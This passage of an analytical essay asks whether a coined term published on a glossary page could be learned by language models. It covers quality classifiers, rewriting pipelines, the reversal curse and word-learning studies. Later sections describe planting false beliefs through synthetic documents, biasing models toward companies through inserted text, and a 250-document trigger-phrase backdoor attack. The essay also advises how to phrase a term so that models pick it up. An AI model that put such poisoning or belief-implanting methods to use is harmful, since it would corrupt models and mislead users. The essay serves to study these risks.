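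Filters for templated text are another obstacle for mass-produced glossaries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports removing "batched auto-generated and templated content" from the model's web training data. Such a filter could well remove tens of thousands of definitions published in one format, though it probably wouldn't remove a hand-written glossary of forty terms.

### How an educational quality classifier works

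Many pipelines then apply a quality classifier. The best-documented one selects educational pages from FineWeb to form a corpus called FineWeb-Edu. Penedo and colleagues had a large language model grade a sample of pages, then trained a much smaller model to imitate its grades, because grading every page with the large model would have cost too much.

The large model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 460,000 randomly chosen pages from 0 to 5 by adding up points. A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, a third if it is coherent and introduces key concepts from school curricula, and a fifth if it is outstanding teaching material. The team focused the instructions on primary and middle school so that the model would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. The criteria do not include factual accuracy.

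The smaller model starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content and style of a text. An existing program computes the embedding e, and the classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · e + b

The team fitted the weights w and the constant b to 410,000 of Llama's grades and checked the result against the other 50,000. They rounded each score to a whole number and kept pages that scored 3 or higher. At that threshold the classifier had an F1 score of 82 percent. F1 falls when the classifier accepts pages that Llama graded below 3 or rejects pages that Llama graded 3 or higher. Because Llama's grades are the standard, the classifier also learns Llama's mistakes.

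According to Emami Gohari and colleagues, a minimum score of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, while a minimum of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. Both filtered versions are published, and a glossary with a score of 2 appears only in the larger one.

Developers use such classifiers because they work, at least on tests of knowledge. In Penedo and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on the educational pages scored 57 percent on a set of school science questions, while a model trained on the same amount of unselected FineWeb text scored 46 percent. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) extended the method to over 100 languages in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. Their tests used generated encyclopedia-like articles as the example of good text.

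Another widely used classifier, built by the DataComp-LM project, is based on different examples of good text. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the project took its examples from generated instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The examples did not include encyclopedias. The Olmo 3 classifier uses the same sources and adds conversations with chatbots, so the 47.1 percent in the HalfLife estimate is the share of pages that sufficiently resemble helpful answers, not the share that are educational.

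Classifiers can also respond to features that have little to do with quality. In an experiment in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), the good examples happened to be shorter than the bad ones, and the classifier learned to use length as a sign of quality.

### What a change of style does to the score

Writing style has a similar effect. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed it to keep all the facts, add none, and change the length by no more than 10 percent. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

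| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages newly admitted at threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

An increase of 0.3 or 0.4 points on a five-point scale can matter because most pages score far below 3, and only a few have to cross it to make a difference. FineWeb-Edu normally keeps about 9 percent of FineWeb's tokens, so admitting another 6 percent of pages would be a large addition, although shares of pages and tokens aren't directly comparable.

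Individual examples show the effect more clearly than the averages. A cheerful review of a cup of chocolate tea scored 0.52 originally and 2.76 after it was rewritten under the heading "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea". The new score rounds to 3, which would get the page into the corpus. A post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from just below 0 to 1.79. By contrast, the score for a description of a classroom exercise on binary code barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15.

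Some of the increase may be deserved, because the grading instructions reward clear organisation and the rewriting model presumably tidied up some pages that needed it. The tea review probably didn't deserve its higher score, since rewriting made it no more useful to a schoolchild. The average score also rose in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined separately.

Master's students graded 100 documents by the same instructions, three students to each document, to test whether the error came from the classifier or from the grades it was trained on. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of the labelling model, Llama 3.1 70B. The documents came from those with the largest gaps between the original and rewritten scores, so the figure can't be applied to ordinary web pages. But it suggests that the large model already scored this kind of text too high, and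 that the small classifier learned to do the same.

### Whether glossary style gains in the same way

The study didn't test glossaries, but there are reasons to expect a similar gain for them. The definition of drellance reads like the opening sentence of a Wikipedia article. Glossaries also tend to use headings and an impersonal tone. A page that defines terms could easily appear to introduce key concepts, which helps to earn the third point.

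Definition pages are less likely to pass an educational filter because of their subject matter. Most of the terms in the specimens described earlier have no place in a school curriculum. FineWeb-Edu also contains a smaller share of pages on business, finance and law than FineWeb does, which suggests that marketing glossaries are less likely to be kept. All three classifiers in the study use an embedding model that handles at most 512 tokens, so a long glossary's score may depend mainly on its introduction.

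Rewriting a glossary in encyclopedic prose would presumably not help if it is already written that way, just as rewriting did not help the classroom exercise. A more useful test would be to have a model rewrite a few thousand of these glossaries as informal blog posts with the same definitions, then count how many drop below the threshold. The classifiers are public, so this would be easy to run. The glossary versions would probably have a moderate advantage under FineWeb-Edu and little or none under Olmo 3's classifier, but this is a guess.

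Style could also matter less if developers filter less. Experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggest that filtering stops improving a model once developers train with enough computing power. The experiments covered only pretraining, without post-training, on one common type of model, and according to the paper, filtering should still be important when computing power is scarce. If developers with plenty of computing power acted on the result, they would let more glossaries into their training data, along with more of everything else.

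### Pages that developers rewrite

Content from a low-scoring page can still end up in training data, because developers now rewrite web pages on a large scale and train models on the new versions. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues mention one project that rewrote two trillion tokens in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They compared a dozen kinds of rewriting, including Wikipedia-style prose, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. In one test, they replaced half of a high-quality training set with tutorials made from pages that had scored 0 or 1 for educational quality. The model trained on this mix did better on their benchmarks than one trained on the high-quality pages alone.

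*From Data to Device* (2026) describes how the developers of a small German model selected pages that scored just below their standard for high educational quality and had them rephrased to raise that quality.

Rewriting can change or delete what a page claims. To measure how often this happens, Graf and colleagues inserted texts into pages that had passed all the filters, then had a language model paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company or product was better than a rival survived in 65.3 percent of 300 documents, while strings of random characters survived in about 1 percent.

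In another of their tests, the inserted texts contained a meaningless string of letters. The string survived in under 7 percent of documents, while the rest of the content survived in 70 percent. Shimomoto, whose theory of authorship appears earlier, expects invented words to survive paraphrase better than ordinary ones. This result is only weak evidence against that, because the string had no function in its sentence, whereas "drellance" is the subject of its own definition, and a model could hardly paraphrase the definition without it. A label such as "canonical, version 1.0" is much easier to leave out. Rewriting might therefore bring a definition into the corpus without its claim to authority.

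### What the inserted claims did to models

Graf and colleagues also tested whether such text changes a model once it is in the corpus. They chose three pairs of rival companies, Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the first company, used 40 in training and kept 20 for the test. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, with the inserted text making up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 percent of the training tokens. They then trained the models on example conversations, a form of post-training called instruction tuning. None of these conversations contained the inserted claims.

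The test compared the probabilities a model assigned to two versions of an answer that differed only in which name came out ahead. A model with no preference would favour the first name about half the time. The table gives the change, in percentage points, from a model of the same size without inserted text.

| Model size (weights) | Inserted share of tokens | Change after pretraining | Change after instruction tuning |
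|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Pretraining on the claims clearly shifted the models' preferences, though a hundred times more text did not double the effect for the largest model. Instruction tuning then removed most of the shift. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of it and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. With only 20 test questions for each pair, a remaining difference of two or three points is weak evidence.

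Even the lowest dose, 0.001 percent of the training data, was large compared with a glossary. The largest model trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, so that dose was about 520,000 tokens, or 520 web pages of average length, all written to instil one preference. Whether the share or the absolute amount matters more is a separate question. Other researchers have implanted a hidden behaviour with only 250 documents.

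The results in the table come from text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The team also tested the same claims without the user and assistant labels, which is closer to how a glossary looks. At the highest dose, the largest model's preference shifted by 18.2 points after pretraining, but after instruction tuning it was 0.3 points below that of the model without inserted text. If learned definitions behaved the same way, most of the worry about glossaries would disappear before a model reached its users. But definitions may persist, because a coinage such as drellance lacks the large body of other text that competes with a learned preference between Boeing and Airbus.

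## What it means for a model to have learned a term

Suppose the drellance glossary survives crawling and filtering, and a model trains on this entry:

> Drellance (noun). A chatbot's growing tendency, as a conversation gets longer, to accept a claim it rejected at the start, even though the user has offered no new argument. Canonical definition, version 1.0.

Knowing a term can mean at least four things, and the model might manage some of them without the others:

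- Defining the word unaided. Asked "What is drellance?" with web search off, the model gives the entry's meaning.
- Understanding the word in a sentence. Told that a clinic dropped a chatbot because of its drellance, the model can explain what worried the clinic.
- Using the word unprompted. A user describes a chatbot that gave in after forty messages of nagging, and the model calls this drellance although nobody has mentioned the word.
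- Applying the word to new cases. Given transcripts that were not in its training data, the model separates those that show drellance from those that don't.

People who can define a term clearly can usually also apply it and use it unprompted, but this is often not true of language models. An experiment in which a model recites a definition therefore supports the premise about uptake. The worrying reading of the premise about behaviour needs evidence that the model applies the term or uses it unprompted.

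### Learning from use and learning from a definition

According to the distributional hypothesis, a word's meaning shows in the contexts where people use it. Zellig Harris argued for this idea in 1954, and the linguist J. R. Firth made a similar case in 1957, when he wrote that we know a word by "the company it keeps". The idea suits language models well, since pretraining consists of predicting words from their contexts.

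Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, turned the idea into a set of measurements. One of them averages a model's surprise at a word over M contexts:

average surprisal = −(1/M) × the sum, over the contexts, of ln p(word, given the context)

If the model has learned the word, this number should be low in contexts where the word comes next and high in contexts where another word does. A model that predicted "drellance" after every mention of a chatbot would do well on average in the first kind of context and badly in the second. Earlier work had looked only at contexts where the word belongs. When Ficarra and colleagues trained small models from scratch, their measures mostly captured different information, so they advise against relying on any single one.

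By this standard, a word that occurs only in its own glossary entry has very little context. The text just before "Drellance" is the end of the previous, unrelated entry. The text after it trains the model to predict the definition from the word. Nobody on the page complains about drellance, measures it or denies that it happened, so the model gets no direct evidence of where the word does or doesn't belong in ordinary sentences.

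Unlike the new word, the words in its definition, such as "claim", "rejected" and "argument", occur in an enormous number of texts. The definition connects the new word to these common words, and models can use that connection when the definition is in their input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes giving the model definitions of made-up words such as "Gigamuru" and asking for a sentence that used each one. The model mostly produced plausible sentences.

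Models can also learn a fair amount about a word from examples of its use alone. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, four example sentences for each of four unfamiliar words and asked which of the four fitted a new sentence. The model was right 71 percent of the time on one dataset and 78 percent on another, where guessing would give 25 percent. Much smaller models did about as well after the team trained them on many such exercises, using roughly as many words as a child hears in a year.

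In all these tests the evidence about the word was in the model's input, and success there doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the word through training. *New News* (2025) reports that as a model trained on new statements got better at answering questions about them from its weights, it sometimes got worse at answering when the same statements were in its input.

### What models know about new Korean words

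The best recent evidence on words that models learn from ordinary training comes from *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), which collected 4,271 new Korean words and expressions and dated each one by its earliest known use. One example is *gapbunssa*, a word for a sudden awkward silence, formed from one syllable of each of three longer words. *KoAGE* tested 21 models with training cutoffs between 2021 and 2026, and compared each model's results on words from before and after its cutoff.

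The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for the 13 proprietary models. Another language model graded the definitions and counted only exact ones as correct.

| Task | Words from before the cutoff | Words from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word, given nothing else | 34.7 | 11.1 |
| Define the word, given one sentence that uses it | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| Choose the right word for a gap in a sentence, from four options | 91.1 | 83.3 |

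The models also failed to define most of the words that existed before the cutoff. In a closer analysis of five models, each could define only 13 to 30 percent of the words that first appeared in the year of its cutoff. Those words had little time to spread, and both time and spread seem to matter. Among words that predated the cutoff, accuracy rose with a word's age and with how often it occurred in the researchers' corpus, which is only a rough guide to the models' training data.

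A term that appears on only one web page starts at a disadvantage to these Korean words, which people were using. The comparison is loose, since models see far more English than Korean and much of the Korean list is slang. Still, it would be odd if models routinely learned terms from a private glossary but took years to learn words in active use.

Most of the models' correct definitions of words from after their cutoff look like good guesses from the words' parts. The proprietary models defined 19.5 percent of the later words whose parts made their meaning plain, and 1.9 percent of the most opaque ones. This is the problem with transparent phrases mentioned earlier. *PhantomBench* (2026) provides a useful control. It assembles plausible terms from pieces of real ones, discards any that occur in a huge web corpus, and checks whether models identify the rest as unfamiliar. Anyone who claims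 that a model learned "canonical drift" from a glossary should first test the model on a made-up phrase like "canonical slope".

With a single sentence of context, the share of words from after the cutoff that models could define rose by about 20 percentage points. Among words that a model had failed to define on their own, context led to exact definitions for 39.8 percent of those from before the cutoff and 25.8 percent of those from after it. Perhaps the models had partly learned some of the older words and could define them only with context.

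The gap-filling scores are higher still. Models chose correctly 85.9 percent of the time even for words they couldn't define, which suggests they have some understanding of those words in a sentence. But with only four options, they could have reached some answers by elimination, and Kim and colleagues treat choosing as weaker evidence than defining.

Seeing more examples of a word doesn't necessarily teach a model what it means. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,127 Chinese buzzwords with about 31 social media posts for each. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 2.05 out of 5 for the accuracy of its definitions when given only the word and 2.50 when also given the posts. The best existing prompting method raised that to 2.95. One of the buzzwords, literally "gutlessness fee", is used to complain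 that a job doesn't pay enough for what the worker puts up with. People who use it in posts assume that readers already know the joke. A glossary entry states the meaning outright, which is an advantage if the aim is only to teach a model to define the word.

Looking up a new word works better than inferring its meaning from the word itself or from a sentence. On 46 words that appeared after the training cutoffs of three recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 gave exact definitions for 11 percent from the word alone, 41 percent with a sentence using it, and 63 percent with web search. This fits the earlier point that retrieval is the easier way for a term to reach a chatbot's answers.

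### Definitions of words a model already knows

Kim and colleagues also asked models how each word had been formed, for instance by joining two whole words or by abbreviating a phrase. The models answered once when given only the word and once when also given its correct definition. For words from after the cutoff, adding the definition raised the proprietary models' average accuracy from 48.5 to 59.3 percent. For older words, accuracy rose only from 53.9 to 57.2 percent, and for older words that a model could already define, the gain was just 0.2 points.

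The researchers conclude that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word resists change, even when the model is given a correct definition. This is only indirect evidence that a glossary redefining "agent" or "honesty" would meet the same resistance. The definitions in the experiment agreed with what the words already meant. A model that can already define a word learns nothing new from reading the definition, so one would expect a gain near zero with or without any resistance. The question was also about how the word was built, not what it meant. Some of the apparent errors were debatable, because human annotators disagree about where abbreviation ends and blending begins.

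The word list leaves out old words with new senses because it is hard to date when a new sense came into common use. The definitions were also in the prompt, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a model trains on them.

*WinoDict* (2022) comes closer to redefinition. It tests whether a model can use a definition in its prompt to interpret a sentence containing the defined word. The models of the time did worse when invented words replaced ordinary ones, and worse still when the new definition was attached to a word they already knew, apparently because the old meaning interfered. Current models may handle this much better in a prompt, where a user can instruct them to set the usual meaning aside, but a pretraining corpus contains no such instruction.

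### Teaching a new word to a frozen model

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a model new words entirely from examples of their use, without the definitions a glossary would give.

A language model has an embedding for each token in its input, much as a quality classifier has one for a whole page. The team added a new token to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and gave it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single", as a starting point. They then added a request like "Give me a [new word] answer" to a set of questions, and paired each question with one reply that showed the intended concept, such as flattery, and one ordinary reply. They trained the model to favour the reply that showed the concept, adjusting only the new embedding and keeping the rest of the model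 frozen. They used 2,100 training examples for each new word.

To measure the result, the team calculated how much of the distance between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples the new word covered:

share of gap closed = (score with the new word − normal score) / (score of training examples − normal score)

Across seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92 percent of the gap. The word for flattery closed all of it, while the word for long answers closed only 36 percent. Since nothing else in the model had changed, it must already have been able to flatter, and the new word only gave users a way to ask for it. This supports the earlier suggestion that learning "drellance" might mostly mean attaching a label to a concept the model already has.

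The model could often describe its new words, too. It described the answers produced by one word, which the researchers had trained on wrong answers, as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, the researchers put them into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. Longer descriptions, which a second model wrote from the first model's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83 percent of the gap on average.

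The model could apply one word, which made it overuse "like", better than it could define it. The word itself closed 103 percent of the gap, but its description closed only 32 percent, and the second model may have achieved even that by noticing all the "likes" in the questionnaire.

Some of the model's definitions would also puzzle a person. In an informal trial, the team trained a word on one-sentence answers, then asked for synonyms and got "lack" as one of them. When they asked the unmodified model for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. An odd definition can thus accurately describe the model's behaviour even though a grader using a dictionary would mark it wrong.

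By design, the method also prevents the model from using the new word unprompted, which is one of the four abilities. Hewitt and colleagues left the list of possible outputs unchanged, so the model can respond to the new token in its input, and can often explain it, but can't produce it.

A glossary entry gives a model much less information than the experiment did. Its word is split into existing tokens, and training on it changes weights throughout the model. More importantly, it offers one definition instead of 2,100 demonstrations, and no matching examples of what the word excludes. The experiment shows that a label can attach very firmly to an existing concept, but not that reading a definition would be enough.

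### From the description back to the word

To use "drellance" unprompted, a model has to get from a description of the behaviour to the word. The glossary entry gives the word first and then the description, and this difference in order matters a great deal.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts about invented people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Thirty of the facts always put the name first, and another thirty put the description first. Each fact appeared in thirty wordings. The researchers then asked the model for the description given the name, and for the name given the description.

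| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

When a model had learned a fact with the name first and was then given the description, it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the same training set. The model can make the inference when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the failure occurs because a training update on "A is B" makes B more likely after A but doesn't train the model to predict A after B.

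A similar pattern appears with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the child only 33 percent of the time. The researchers call this evidence tentative because they didn't know what GPT-4 had trained on.

More training data doesn't necessarily fix the reversal curse. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that most names and facts are rare even in trillions of tokens, so many of them will appear in only one order. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that ordinary training left a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, near 0 percent on reversed facts, although the training data showed many other facts in both orders. Training the model to restore hidden words helped, but only if those words sometimes included the name.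 Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that changing the training data is enough to get ordinary models to recall facts in the reverse direction. A glossary's author can't control how developers train their models, but a developer's choices could help by accident. Some developers have web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and one of the questions might go from the description to the term, such as "What do you call it when a chatbot gives in for no good reason?"

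*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every sentence should be reversible. "Drellance is a fault of chatbots" doesn't imply that every fault of a chatbot is drellance. A full definition should be reversible, because it is meant to pick out exactly the cases the word covers.

The reversal curse is reassuring about coined terms, because a model trained only on the usual kind of entry, with the word first, could perhaps explain "drellance" when asked but would be very unlikely to bring it up. An author who wanted the word to spread would do better to put the description first, as in "When a chatbot gives in to a claim it had rejected, and the user has offered no new argument, that is drellance", and better still to publish many sentences that use the word.

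This protects less against redefinitions, because models already produce words such as "honesty" and "agent" without help. Glossaries directly train the step from word to meaning, and if a model learned a new meaning for one of these words, that step would be enough to affect how it read a request. The main obstacle to learning the new meaning is still the large amount of text that uses the word in its ordinary sense.

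Small models can also fail to produce a word that they seem to recognise. *Before the Word* (2026) examines cases in which a model picks out the right description but can't produce the name. One model from the Qwen family had 65 such items and named only 30 correctly. The paper warns that a model this weak may just be struggling with the task, so the numbers shouldn't be read as a machine version of the tip-of-the-tongue state.

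### Defining a concept and applying it

A model can also define a concept correctly and then misapply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from why exams work for people. People misunderstand a haiku in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get the definition and every example wrong in the same way, so a few good questions can expose the mistake. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they can pass the same questions without having the concept.

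The team tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to classify examples, to produce an example that met certain conditions, and to edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The models failed 40 percent of both the production and the editing tasks. The paper gives a failure rate of 0.55 for classification, on a scale where 1 means guessing, so the models got a little over a quarter of those answers wrong. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

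GPT-4o and the other models in the study are now well out of date, and current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But people have written about the concepts in the study for decades and given many examples. A term with a single definition and no examples should be harder for a model to apply, unless the definition describes something the model can already recognise.

### Testing the drellance entry

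Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on the drellance entry, often enough to have some effect, and keeps a second copy that has never trained on it. The table lists a test for each ability and a guess at how the trained copy would do with web search off.

| Ability | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | "What is drellance?" | Good, because the question runs in the same order as the entry |
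| Understanding | "A clinic dropped its chatbot because of its drellance. What was the clinic worried about?" | Fairly good, if the model can define the word |
| Using unprompted | Describe the behaviour and ask what to call it | Near zero |
| Applying | "Which of these transcripts show drellance?" | Uneven, and better on clear cases |

The clinic sentence is a better test than a sentence about a chatbot that caved in after forty messages, because it contains almost no clues to the term's meaning. The untrained copy could infer the meaning of the term in the chatbot sentence from the context alone.

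Counting how often a model uses the word unprompted would miss a small effect. Berglund and colleagues used a more sensitive test for names. Applied here, the tester gives the model a description of the behaviour, then compares the probability of "drellance" with the probabilities of other invented words from the same glossary. If "drellance" is no more likely than the rest, the model has not learned to get from the behaviour to the word.

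The transcripts need to include near misses, such as the earlier case of the user who produces a supporting document, a chatbot that accepts a false claim at message forty but had never rejected it, and a chatbot that grows more stubborn over time. The untrained copy should sort the transcripts twice, once with only the word and once with the definition in its prompt. If the trained copy does as well with the word alone as the untrained copy does with the definition, the word has come to stand for the concept. If both copies do equally badly with the word alone, training taught the model at most to recite a sentence.

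For some transcripts, the question of whether the term applies would have no right answer. The entry doesn't specify whether an old argument in new words counts as a new argument, so two models that reproduce the entry perfectly could give different answers about a user who keeps rephrasing the same point. If people used the word, they would gradually settle the question, and a model trained on their sentences could learn the answer.

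## How much text it takes to implant a term or a claim

A glossary usually gives each term one page, and often only one paragraph. The argument about these pages assumes that so little text can be enough for a model to learn the term. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by pretraining one model with a single definition page and another without it. In the closest experiments, researchers typically used hundreds or thousands of documents to plant each false claim or odd behaviour.

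### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Researchers who want a model to treat a false claim as true often use synthetic document fine-tuning. They have one language model write thousands of documents as if the claim were true, then train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used the method to plant 24 false claims, one at a time. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F.

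The team first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with supporting reasons and likely consequences. A language model then listed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, proposed specific examples of each kind, and wrote and revised them. A full run used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens on a single claim. Generating them cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model.

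The researchers mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture. The model had already been post-trained, but this training used the same task as pretraining. They also put a short marker before each synthetic document and left it out of the loss. Without the marker and the web pages, models tended to bring up the planted subject where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on false claims about an ALS drug mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy.

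### Measuring the depth of a belief

In these experiments, "belief" is shorthand for behaving as if a claim were true. Slocum and colleagues measured its depth in three ways.

The researchers tested generalisation by giving the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. They asked the model with the cake claim to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which the claim could affect because hotter ovens might wear out sooner.

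To test robustness, they told the model that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

The last measure used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The team trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations h for statements already known to be true or false:

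p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

They fitted the probe's weights w and constant b to the known statements, then applied the probe to the planted claim and to the fact it replaced. They counted the claim as implanted if the probe classified it as true and the fact as false.

Synthetic documents did well on all three measures, except with the most absurd claims. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Putting a claim in the prompt worked about as well in ordinary tasks, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. A chatbot may be similarly easy to argue out of a definition it has just looked up, but would be harder to argue out of one that training has firmly implanted.

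Glossary definitions would need slightly different tests. To test generalisation for "drellance", a developer could ask the model to design a monitoring system for a customer service chatbot and see whether the design addresses the problem and calls it "drellance". To test robustness, the developer could tell the model that the word doesn't exist.

### How many documents a belief takes

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims by how much the model's existing knowledge opposed them.

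| Kind of claim | Example | What it has to overcome |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No contrary text |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Some news reports |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
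| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

They then trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or between 1 million and 5 million tokens. They tested no sizes in between, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range. At 10,000 documents, the models' answers to direct questions matched most of the subtle claims and the claims about events before the cutoff. Belief in the egregious claims kept rising with more text.

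Repeating documents could partly substitute for writing more of them. When the team used only 2,000 different documents but kept the number of training steps the same, the more plausible claims were implanted about as well as with 40,000, but belief in one egregious claim fell from 80 to 50 percent. Training went through the smaller set about twenty times, whereas pretraining usually goes over a web page only once or a few times.

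A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the original description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but it was much worse at using the claim in related tasks. Plain explanatory text also worked less well than documents with a setting, such as news stories or memos, even when the total number of tokens was the same. A glossary entry is plain explanatory text, so publishing 2,000 rewordings of the drellance entry might teach a model to define the word without teaching it to use the concept.

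Across several model families with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, the larger models learned to treat the planted claims as true at least as much as the smaller ones did.

A model can learn to recite a claim from much less text. In the reversal-curse experiment described earlier, GPT-3 gave the right description for half of the invented names after training on thirty wordings of each invented fact. Like newly coined terms, those names had no earlier meaning.

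### What one document per fact can teach

A more recent experiment, in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), included a condition with only one document per fact, but it addressed a different question, whether a single model could be trained to accept any statement placed inside a special tag in its prompt. Each training document came after a tag containing the false fact that the document assumed. Sutradhar and Roger then put facts the model had never trained on into the tag and tested whether it used them as its own knowledge.

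In one test, researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 40 false facts, using a different number of documents for each, and tested it on 80 other false facts.

| Documents per training fact | Share of answers that follow the new fact | Share that follow it without citing the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30% | 8% |
| 1 | 44% | 21% |
| 10 | 46% | 21% |
| 100 | 56% | 28% |
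| 500 | 57% | 32% |

The paper's text gives 8 percent as the result for one document per fact, but its table lists that as the original model's score. The test facts were in the prompt, so the figures measure how much text it took to teach a habit of accepting tagged statements, not how many documents it takes to put a fact into the weights. Forty documents, one for each fact, had a noticeable effect on that habit. The number of different facts mattered more. In a larger experiment with 100 documents per fact, belief in new facts on simple questions rose from 9 percent for the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000.

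Sutradhar and Roger also used the ordinary method to train 25 separate models, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact, and found a side effect. They asked whether various things were "real or fictional" and read off the probability each model gave to "real". The list included 24 invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, and a real match for each. Their score was:

separation = average p(real) for real things − average p(real) for invented things

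The original model assigned real things a 0.946 probability of being real and invented things 0.008, a separation of 0.938. The 25 models still rated real things highly, at 0.963 on average, but their average for invented things was 0.343, which reduced the separation to 0.620. Separation fell less for famous fiction such as Hogwarts, from 0.992 to 0.925.

A few glossary pages probably wouldn't have this effect, since each model had trained on 10,000 documents. But the result makes uptake harder to test. A model trained on many documents that confidently state made-up things may accept "drellance" as a real word only because it has become more willing to accept invented words in general. A tester should also ask it about made-up words that appeared in none of the training documents.

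### Why a trigger needs fewer documents than a concept

The best-known evidence that a small amount of text can change a model comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

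The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. The number of poisoned documents also mattered far more than their share of the data when the team taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests.

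A page's share of the corpus is therefore a poor measure of how much it can influence a model. A glossary's author doesn't necessarily need more pages every time developers enlarge their training data. However, the largest models in the experiment trained on only 260 billion tokens, and recent corpora are many times larger.

The result doesn't show that 250 pages can teach a model a concept. All 250 documents taught the model to write incoherently after one fixed phrase, and the test checked only whether it did so. To apply "drellance", a model would have to sort conversations unlike any it had trained on. Souly and colleagues studied only a few simple behaviours and left open whether complex ones need more data.

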